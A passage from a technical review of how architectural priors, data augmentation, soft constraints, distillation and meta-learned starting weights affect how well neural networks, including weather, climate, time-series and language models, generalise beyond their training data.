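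The cleanest test is to make forecasts before the outcomes exist. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) does this for activity on 400 popular projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The series count events such as new issues and code updates, and they change abruptly when a project releases a new version or its contributors leave. The table shows median errors up to 12 February 2026, divided by the error of always predicting zero. The last column scores the whole predicted range of outcomes rather than a single number.

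| Method | Type | Point forecast | Predicted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | Pretrained | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 0.76 | 2.27 |
| Moirai 2.0 | Pretrained | 0.79 | 2.15 |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 0.79 | 2.34 |
| Repeating the last season | Simple rule | 1.27 | 2.95 |
| Theta | Statistical | 1.52 | 2.49 |
| Exponential smoothing | Statistical | 2.80 | 2.23 |

The four pretrained models took the first four places and were the only ones to beat a forecast of zero on the median point error. But even TimesFM did slightly worse than the zero forecast on the predicted range, presumably because many of the series have long quiet periods. The daily and weekly results cover less than six weeks, and Garza and colleagues expect the rankings to change.

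Leakage may matter less than its frequency suggests. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared 299 stretches of daily rainfall that are in the training files of Chronos with 300 from nearby gauges that are not. The four Chronos models tested did slightly worse on the rainfall they had trained on. After adjusting for how hard each stretch was to forecast, Yang and colleagues estimated that training on the data could plausibly reduce the error by at most 5.2%, or 5.7% if neighbouring gauges do not count as independent. This limit applies to one model family and one kind of data. They also mention an earlier experiment with a small transformer, in which training on correlated series from the same period changed the error by about 12% on average.

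Rainfall recorded after the models' release was about 8% easier to forecast than earlier rainfall that was not in the training files. A live test shows how well a model forecasts new data, but a change in the model's score does not measure leakage, because the data have changed too.

Pretrained models can fail on patterns that a structured model handles easily. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on very simple series, and they struggled with exponential growth. Such growth is an example of the first kind of change, because the values leave the familiar range while the law stays the same. A structured model that uses the rule $x_{t+1} = a\,x_t$ has one unknown number and continues the growth exactly. The pretrained models also made poor use of leading indicators, which are series that help predict what another series will do later.

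A strong prior can also compete on real data. FLAIR, the method in *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026), fits each series separately and assumes that a periodic series repeats one shape at varying levels. On a benchmark of 25 datasets, its error was lower than that of the pretrained Chronos-Bolt on one overall measure (0.678 against 0.791) and higher on the other (0.716 against 0.624). In recent benchmarks described in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), pretrained models were competitive with carefully tuned specialised models but did not beat them, and they did worse than statistical methods on irregular series.

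### When the connections change

A graph is a compromise between modelling each series separately, which assumes no links between them, and modelling them jointly, which allows every link. The traffic dataset Han and colleagues used has 862 road sensors and 742,182 possible directed links, but a graph based on the road map would connect each sensor to only a few others.

Suppose sensors A and B are on two roads that lead to sensor C. A counts 400 cars, B counts 200, and C then counts 600. One day the road from A to C closes, and C counts only the cars that pass B. How a graph model copes depends on where its links come from:

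- A model with a fixed map still adds A's cars and predicts too many at C.
- A model that learned its links during training and then froze them makes the same mistake.
- A model that computes its links from current data, as attention does, can drop A, but only if its inputs reveal the closure and it has learned from similar events how to respond.
- A model whose map someone has just corrected is right immediately and needs no new data.

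The last model succeeds because the rule "add up the incoming traffic" still works when, for example, drivers from A divert through B and the count at B rises. A fixed graph is therefore a good choice when the connections are known and someone keeps them up to date. A learned graph is better when the links change in ways that no map records, such as when a new stadium makes two distant roads busy on the same evenings. But it needs enough recent data to find the new links, and it may also find false ones.

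Han and colleagues tested only the two extremes. On the traffic data, a transformer's error was 0.645 with all links and 0.558 with none. These results show that unrestricted links can increase error, but they provide little evidence about a road map, which excludes nearly all links.

### Stronger storms and unfamiliar oceans

The state of the atmosphere can move outside the range in a model's training data, even though the laws governing it do not change. Learned weather models train on reanalysis data, which reconstruct past weather by combining observations with a physical model. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one such model, FourCastNet, can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. FourCastNet is a transformer that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead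 and repeats this step for longer forecasts.

The researchers trained 25 copies from scratch, five on each of five versions of the data from 1979 to 2015. They then tested them on 20 of the strongest tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2023, roughly Category 5 storms. The central pressure of all 20 storms fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa), and lower pressure means a stronger storm.

| Removed from training | Forecasts for the strongest storms |
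|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong tropical storms | About the same |
| All tropical storms below 988 hPa | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Storms below 988 hPa in one ocean region only | Below 970 hPa for many storms in that region |

The random removal rules out the smaller dataset as the cause of the failure in the third row. When the copies in that row started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for five days, while nearly all the forecasts from copies trained on strong storms fell below 970 hPa. The error is especially dangerous because nothing in the forecast indicates it.

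The fourth row contains two experiments, one for the North Atlantic and one for the Western Pacific. In both, FourCastNet predicted that the storms would intensify, although its training data included no strong storms from that region. It still did worse than the copies trained on all the data, matching them on only three of the 13 Western Pacific storms. Storms in the two regions develop in much the same way, which probably matters more than low pressure itself. The training data for the third row included low-pressure storms outside the tropics, but these have a different physical mechanism and did not help.

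An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, because the copies trained without any strong tropical storms predicted global weather, weaker storms and even the paths of the strongest storms about as well as the others.

Adding a physical constraint might not fix this either. In a real cyclone, the wind nearly balances the forces from pressure and rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance near the storm's centre whether or not it had trained on strong storms, so the violation does not explain why only some copies failed. Sun and colleagues expect other learned weather models to have the same limitation, but they tested only one because training was expensive. They leave open whether models with built-in physics would do better.

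More recent models forecast real cyclones well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use improved on the leading European physics-based system by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. However, their training data included strong storms, so this does not contradict Sun and colleagues. In a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, cited in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), physics-based models did better than learned ones on record-breaking weather.

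### Warmer climates

Climate projections require models to work outside the range of past data for decades. An early attempt to combine physics with learning, *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018), replaced only the small-scale processes in a climate model with a neural network. After training on one climate, the network failed when the seas were 4 °C warmer. When trained on both a cooler and a warmer climate, it could interpolate between them.

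NeuralGCM follows the same plan with modern methods. It solves the physical equations for large-scale air movements and adds a neural network for processes too small for its grid, such as those in clouds. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) explains that the network learns to correct the difference between the equations' output and the reanalysis. The original paper, *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), found reasonable results when seas were 1 or 2 °C warmer but unrealistic results at 4 °C. The warmer simulations also drifted over the years.

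In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a newer version and compared it with seven physics-based models. The table shows the average response per degree of sea warming in 36-year simulations.

| | Physics-based models, +4 °C | NeuralGCM, +2 °C | NeuralGCM, +4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming of the air near the surface | 1.05 °C | 0.97 °C | 0.75 °C |
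| Increase in rain and snow | 3.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% |

When the seas were 4 °C warmer, the air near the surface warmed by about 3.0 °C in NeuralGCM and 4.2 °C in the physics-based models. Chen and colleagues expected somewhat less warming in NeuralGCM because it does not simulate how the land responds.

NeuralGCM made larger errors in the circulation than in the global averages. In the physics-based models, the southern jet stream moved towards the pole by 0.38 degrees of latitude per degree of warming, but in NeuralGCM it moved towards the equator by 0.64. Despite its built-in equations, NeuralGCM also cooled the air high above the tropics far too much. In the historical data, the upper atmosphere cooled while the surface warmed, mainly because of carbon dioxide and ozone. NeuralGCM receives neither as an input, so it probably learned this correlation and applied it where it does not hold.

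*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compares eight learned and hybrid models and suggests that built-in physics is not essential for a plausible surface response. Six groups trained their models on reanalysis data from 1979 to 2014, then ran simulations with seas 2 and 4 °C warmer. Physics-based models predict that land will warm more than the sea.

| Model | Type | Response to warmer seas |
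|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Physics and learning | Plausible, with extra warming over land |
| DLESyM | Learned, convolutional | Plausible, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather, two versions | Learned, mostly attention | Warming, but no extra over land |
| ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 | Learned, various designs | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |

Most of these models had reproduced the climate of recent decades more closely than a conventional physics-based model did. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) therefore calls testing on historical data necessary but insufficient.

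We can't tell from the table whether the physical equations help, because the models differ in many other ways. DLESyM, for example, needs a sea temperature at every point on the globe, so its developers filled in the land with values from nearby seas and raised those by 2 or 4 °C as well. This may have helped it simulate warming over land, although Henn and colleagues doubt that such choices explain all the differences between models. A controlled test would train the same network on the same data with and without the physical equations, but none of the eight submissions provides such a pair.

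Henn and colleagues' rules for the comparison also barred carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rose steadily throughout the training period, so a model can use it to infer the date and memorise when each major El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, occurred. As a result of this restriction, ACE2.1 underestimated the warming trend, which a similar version with carbon dioxide as an input had captured.

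### Text from unfamiliar sources

A recent experiment with language models comes closer to a controlled test, though the shift is between kinds of text rather than over time. Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026), in *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, changed only the function that turns attention scores into weights. Softmax weights add up to one, so two equally relevant words can get at most half each. The alternative, a sigmoid, gives each word its own weight between zero and one, so both can get a weight near one.

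Kang and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on general web text. Each layer had 12 attention heads, which compute attention in parallel, and they varied how many heads used each function. They trained five copies of each version, with the same data order and starting weights across versions. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better.

| Text | All softmax | Half and half | All sigmoid |
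|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, as in training | 21.3 | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| News articles | 24.5 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Tweets | 133.7 | 140.1 | 152.9 |
| Computer code | 14.4 | 13.8 | 11.7 |
| Biomedical papers | 64.3 | 60.5 | 47.2 |
| Scientific preprints | 105.0 | 99.5 | 76.9 |

On familiar text, the all-sigmoid model's perplexity was only 2.5% higher than the all-softmax model's. It was 27% lower on the two kinds of scientific paper and 14% higher on tweets. One would expect this of an inductive bias, which matters more when the data do less to determine the answer.

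On four of the 15 unfamiliar kinds of text, however, including news, the gap between the best and worst versions was no larger than on the training text. Kang and colleagues suggest that softmax suits short, informal texts, where a few words carry most of the information, and that the sigmoid suits long, technical ones. They proposed this after seeing the results, and it does not fit news articles, which are fairly long but slightly favoured softmax. The study also covers only one model size and one training collection.

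Choosing a version by its score on familiar text would have favoured softmax, which did worst on code and scientific papers. A mixture was safer, because on 13 of the 15 kinds of text the version that came last was one of the two pure ones. A mixture came last on the other two, but it was not significantly worse than the best version.

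## Can a flexible model acquire the prior by other means?

A flexible model can acquire a prior with little or no change to its architecture. The prior can come from its training examples, a penalty in its loss function, its starting weights or another network.

### Training on transformed copies

The simplest method is data augmentation, which trains a network on transformed copies of its examples. It works with any architecture and doesn't slow down the trained network. However, the network learns the symmetry only approximately, and mostly for inputs like those it trained on.

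Wang measured the remaining asymmetry in the simulated worlds described earlier, by comparing each model's error at its worst orientation with its error at the orientations in the original training data. Without rotated copies, the unconstrained network's error was typically 12.7 times higher in a flat world and 17.2 times higher in a three-dimensional one. With copies at every orientation, the ratio fell to between 1.06 and 1.46. For the equivariant model it is exactly 1, because the prediction and the correct answer $y$ rotate together, which leaves the distance between them unchanged:

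$$\lVert f(gx) - gy\rVert = \lVert g\,(f(x) - y)\rVert = \lVert f(x)-y\rVert .$$

This holds for any weights, so even an untrained equivariant model makes equally large errors at every orientation, and the guarantee does not make those errors small. In three dimensions, the equivariant model's squared error was still about 43% of the error from predicting no change, and the unconstrained network fitted the familiar orientations at least as well.

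A network can also learn a symmetry for some classes and fail to apply it to others. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin (2024) trained networks on handwritten digits, showing some digits at every rotation and others at only a few. Fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers all failed to recognise the second group at angles missing from the training data. Perin's theory, which covers very wide networks, predicts success only when the classes are distinct enough and the rotated copies of each digit are close enough together. Augmentation should therefore include every class.

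Direct comparisons with built-in symmetry have given mixed results. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) describes one study that found no advantage for equivariant networks in image classification, and another in which they clearly beat augmented networks at labelling the regions of spherical images. Larger networks and datasets narrowed that gap but did not close it. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe comparisons in which models with built-in rotation symmetry improved faster as data grew, but augmented models could be more accurate when data was scarce. A prior is usually expected to help most when data is scarce, so this is the opposite of the usual pattern.

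Augmentation can also do harm when the transformed copies are unrealistic, as when quarter turns lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy on mostly upright photographs.

### Averaging and standard poses

Averaging makes any trained network exactly symmetric under a finite group $G$. The network processes every transformed copy of the input, and each output is transformed back before the average:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{-1} f(gx).$$

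Suppose a classifier gives a tissue slide a 90% probability of showing a tumour, and gives 60%, 80% and 70% to copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The average is 75%. If the slide arrives rotated by any of these angles, the classifier produces the same four numbers in a different order, so the average is still 75%.

Averaging a trained model's predictions over transformed copies of the input requires no retraining, but each prediction takes as many runs as there are transformations. Four runs may be acceptable, but ten elements have 3,628,800 orderings, which is too many. For a continuous group such as all rotations, a finite sample gives only approximate symmetry.

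A method that takes less computation is to rotate each input to a standard pose, run an ordinary network once and rotate the answer back. For example, a program could find an object's longest axis and turn the object until that axis is vertical. If the rule always picks a single pose, every rotated copy reaches the network in the same pose.

The weakness of this method is that a tiny change to the input can change the pose completely. Suppose an oval is 1.01 units wide and 1.00 high. If its width shrinks to 1.00 and its height grows to 1.01, the longest axis jumps by 90 degrees, and the network receives a very different input. Lippmann and Hamprecht explain that no rule for choosing a pose can avoid such jumps in every case. Averaging over a few candidate poses, with less weight on those close to a jump, reduces the problem.

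A single pose for the whole object also does not align repeated parts with each other. If the same chemical group occurs twice in a molecule, pointing in different directions, the network still receives two different patterns. Giving every atom its own reference frame, based on its neighbours, makes the two patterns identical. The network then has to convert directions between frames when it passes messages between atoms, and many existing designs do not do this accurately.

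### Making the structured solution cheap

A penalty in the loss function can turn a symmetry into a soft constraint. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, put a structured path $A$ and an unrestricted path $B$ side by side in every layer and penalise their weights differently:

$$\text{layer}(x) = Ax + Bx, \qquad \text{penalty} = \frac{\lVert A\rVert^2}{2\sigma_a^2} + \frac{\lVert B\rVert^2}{2\sigma_b^2}.$$

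Path $A$ can contain only weights that respect the symmetry, while $B$ can contain any weights. Setting $\sigma_a$ much larger than $\sigma_b$ makes the prior penalise weights in $A$ much less than weights in $B$. In some experiments, $\sigma_a^2$ was 100,000 and $\sigma_b^2$ was 1.

Suppose a layer adds up two inputs whose order barely matters, and the best weights are 3.0 and 3.2. The network can put 3.1 and 3.1 in $A$, and −0.1 and +0.1 in $B$. The penalty is then about 0.0001 for $A$ and 0.01 for $B$, whereas putting both weights entirely in $B$ would give a penalty of 9.62. Training therefore strongly favours using $A$ for the part of the weights that fits the symmetry and $B$ only for the rest.

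The total training error grows with the number of examples, while the penalty for a given set of weights stays the same. With enough data, fitting even a small real asymmetry therefore reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. In the simple crossover model, a soft constraint can keep much of the structured model's early advantage without its unavoidable error $b$. For the same reason, the unrestricted path remains after training, whereas Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues switched off their free layers by the end.

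Finzi and colleagues tested the method on simulated physical systems. It did about as well as a fully equivariant network when the symmetry was exact, and about as well as an unconstrained network when the symmetry was wrong. It beat both when the symmetry was approximate, as for a pendulum in wind.

They also built a version in which the structured path is a convolution. The next table shows its error on CIFAR-10 photographs and on three tabular datasets reshaped into small images.

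| Network | CIFAR-10 (% wrong) | Energy | Fertility | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 37.6 | 0.39 | 0.049 | 0.66 |
| Both paths | 12.6 | 0.73 | 0.060 | 0.69 |
| Convolutional | 12.0 | 1.34 | 0.076 | 0.79 |

On photographs, the soft prior gave nearly all the benefit of a convolution. On the tables, it avoided part of the harm on average, although results varied a lot between runs, especially on Energy.

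The method needs at least as many weights as an unrestricted network, so it loses a convolution's savings in memory and computation. Someone also has to specify the symmetry. For simulated robots, Finzi and colleagues identified which inputs were joint angles, velocities or orientations. The prior made reinforcement learning more efficient on most of these robots but destabilised training on a humanoid. In a separate test of predicting motion 100 steps ahead, the prior reduced the error for a swimming robot from 3.9% to 2.75% but raised it for a four-legged one from 16% to 20%.

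### Starting close to a convolution

A transformer can also start with local attention and then be free to change it. Giri (2025), in *IBiT*, multiplies each attention weight by a learned mask. At the start of training, the mask has roughly the shape

$$m_{ij} \approx e^{-d_{ij}^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between patches $i$ and $j$. If $\sigma$ is one patch width, a neighbouring patch keeps 61% of its attention weight before rescaling, while a patch five widths away keeps less than a thousandth of a percent. The mask also scales the gradients, so the network at first learns mainly from nearby patches. After training, the early layers still had strong local patterns, and the later layers had lost much of the initial bias. Kreiman and colleagues' molecular transformer, by comparison, learned to favour nearby atoms without any such start.

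Giri trained small transformers with 6 million parameters on ImageNet alone. The version with masks reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for the published transformer it was based on and 71.5% in Giri's rerun of that model. But Giri also dropped CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another. With CutMix, the masks raised accuracy by only 0.7 points over the rerun. Giri did not test the ordinary transformer without CutMix, so most of the gain could come from removing CutMix rather than from the masks.

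### Learning from a teacher

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained teacher. If the teacher has a useful prior, its outputs reflect that prior, and the student can acquire some of it. DeiT, introduced in 2020, used a convolutional teacher to help a vision transformer learn from less data. The student keeps its flexible architecture, but someone must first train a good teacher. The student also learns to match the teacher only on the images used for distillation.

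Distillation can also go from a transformer to a convolutional network. In *X-Distill*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer with 304 million parameters, to teach ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11 million. They trained ResNet-18 to reproduce DINOv2's output for each of 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, then trained it further as a robot's vision system, with 10 demonstrations for each simulated task and 20 to 25 for each real one.

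| Vision network | Success on 34 simulated tasks | Success on 5 real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 from random weights | 64.1% | 41.9% |
| DINOv2 | 66.2% | 31.4% |
| ResNet-18 taught by DINOv2 | 87.2% | 75.6% |

Shao and colleagues did not include a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, so part of the gain may come from the extra photographs rather than the teacher. A better-controlled test on 29 of the simulated tasks used the same teacher and photographs for two students of equal size. The convolutional student succeeded 90.7% of the time and the transformer student 57.2%. Distillation therefore didn't make up for the transformer's lack of a convolutional prior when the robot had only ten demonstrations.

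### Learning where to start

The starting weights of a network can hold a prior too. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, used meta-learning to find good starting weights for four architectures, training 430 models in total. For each practice task, the network takes one training step from its starting weights $\theta$:

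$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \odot \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta).$$

The procedure then adjusts $\theta$ and the step sizes $\alpha$ (one for each weight) to reduce the error of $\theta'$ on new examples of the same task. After thousands of tasks, a single step is enough to learn a new task fairly well.

In one experiment, the networks had to learn a rule such as "small and striped" from labelled pictures of objects with four features. With five examples, accuracy across the architectures ranged from 63.5% to 71.7% when the starting weights were random, and from 82.3% to 85.8% when they were meta-learned. With 15 examples, meta-learning reduced the gap between the best and worst architectures from 2.8 percentage points to 0.9.

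Larger differences remained when the networks had to distinguish 20 handwritten characters, given five examples of each. The table compares networks that took 200 steps from random weights with networks that took one step from meta-learned weights. All were tested on alphabets not used in meta-training.

| Architecture | Random weights | Meta-learned on all training alphabets | Meta-learned on ancient alphabets only |
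|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

Meta-learning cut the transformer's gap to the convolutional network from 62 points to 5, but the LSTM fell slightly further behind. When the practice tasks used only ancient alphabets, the transformer lost 34 points and the convolutional network 5. Having fewer alphabets does not explain the drop, because practice on five European alphabets worked almost as well as practice on all of them.

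Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture constrains a network less than its starting weights do, except when the network must generalise far beyond its practice tasks. Their method also learned the step sizes, so starting weights alone may not explain all of the improvement. The method's main limitation is that it needs many related tasks. Each model practised for at least 10,000 rounds of four tasks, which is possible only where someone can generate tasks or already has many.

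### Practising on artificial languages

For language, a program can generate the practice data. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, started from a Bayesian model that gives every possible language a probability before it receives any data. Languages with short definitions, such as "one or more copies of AB" (AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on), get high probabilities. McCoy and Griffiths drew thousands of languages from this model and used them to meta-learn the starting weights of an LSTM.

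They then tested the network on 56 languages that it had not practised on. It needed about as many examples as a Bayesian learner, while the same network with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many. It also learned each language in at most two and a half minutes, whereas the Bayesian learner took up to seven days. The method worked less well for transformers, possibly because they are worse at some of the operations that define these languages.

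Transformers can benefit from a simpler procedure. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained them to predict the next symbol in an artificial language, then trained them on English text. The best language they tried has 64 types of bracket. Every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, but pairs may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". Sentences have similar dependencies between distant words, which usually nest and occasionally cross.

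A model with one billion parameters used 33% fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) than a comparison run to reach the same error, counting both the brackets and the English it was trained on. The comparison run used about 1.6 billion tokens, which is few for a language model, so the saving may differ in larger runs.

The type and amount of practice data both matter. In experiments with a smaller model, about 30 million tokens of brackets worked best, and further practice made the model worse at English. Practising on random strings was worse than no practice, so extra training steps cannot explain the benefit. Attention heads that the model developed for brackets remained important for its grammar after it learned English.

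The same idea works for images. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025), vision transformers first trained on 3.8 million samples generated by simple algorithms, which took 1% of the training budget. They then matched the accuracy of full ImageNet training with 28% (about 108 million) fewer image samples. ImageNet has 1.3 million images, so the 108 million includes repeated uses of the same images. This first stage shortened training but did not reduce the number of different photographs needed.

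### Removing order from a trained model

Sometimes a network nearly learns a symmetry, and a small edit can make it exact. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that take a table with some labelled rows and predict the labels of the rest. The order of the columns should not matter, but changing it could shift a model's accuracy by up to 8 percentage points.

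These models were sensitive to column order because they attach position information to columns. Biloš and colleagues set one matrix of position weights to zero in TabPFNv2 and removed the position codes from TabICLv2. Neither edit required retraining, and average accuracy on 49 datasets was essentially unchanged. The edited models are exactly invariant, but only to some reorderings. TabPFNv2 groups columns in pairs, so its output no longer depends on the order of the pairs or the order within each pair. TabICLv2's output is unchanged by circular shifts, in which every column moves along and the last ones return to the front.

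The same edit to an older model, TabICLv1, made it ignore every reordering but lowered its accuracy by about 15 points. When several columns contain the same mix of values, the edited model cannot tell them apart within a row, so it fails like the order-blind learner of ten-bit strings, which could not learn whether the first bit is 1. The correct symmetry is a weaker one, in which moving a column in all rows at once changes nothing but swapping two values within a single row may change the label.

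TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 could do without position information because the way they group columns also lets them tell columns apart. When Biloš and colleagues removed that grouping signal as well, TabICLv2 lost 50 points on a dataset designed to expose the problem. Training without position codes from the start did much less harm than removing them later. TabICLv1 lost only 0.8 points when retrained without them. Another model, Mitra, has no position information and ignores column order by design, yet it is about as accurate as the others.

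### Outside the practice data

A symmetry that a network learns, unlike one built into its architecture, may not hold outside the training data, because many functions agree on that data and differ elsewhere. Bencomo and colleagues found a clear case of this when they trained networks to learn functions that give the remainder after division by a fixed number. After training on odd divisors up to 39, the networks did reasonably well on even divisors in the same range. But after training on divisors up to 20, all four architectures failed badly on divisors from 21 to 40.

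McCoy and Griffiths' network has a similar limit. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, tested it on strings of $n$ As followed by $n$ Bs, where the network has to predict when the string ends. The original test scored only the 25 most frequent strings, many of which are usually in the training data.

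| Training strings | Largest $n$ in training | Largest $n$ with the correct ending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 |

Beyond these lengths, the network predicted the end too early. Neither the architecture nor the data made this failure inevitable, since an LSTM can in principle count without such a limit and the Bayesian learner found the correct rule from 1,000 strings.

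Well and colleagues argue that the network never acquired a Bayesian prior. A Bayesian prior stays in the objective throughout learning, like the penalty on the two-path layer, whereas starting weights affect only where the search begins, so training can move away from them. McCoy and Griffiths stopped after 6 to 15 passes over the data for the smaller training sets. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, error on new strings rose while training error kept falling, most clearly in languages with few repeated strings.

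For some simple linear models, stopping training early is provably equivalent to having a prior centred on the starting weights, but the proof does not cover this network. Despite the criticism, the starting weights were of some use. After training on strings with at most four As, the network counted correctly up to 51, so it had learned something about counting from its practice languages.
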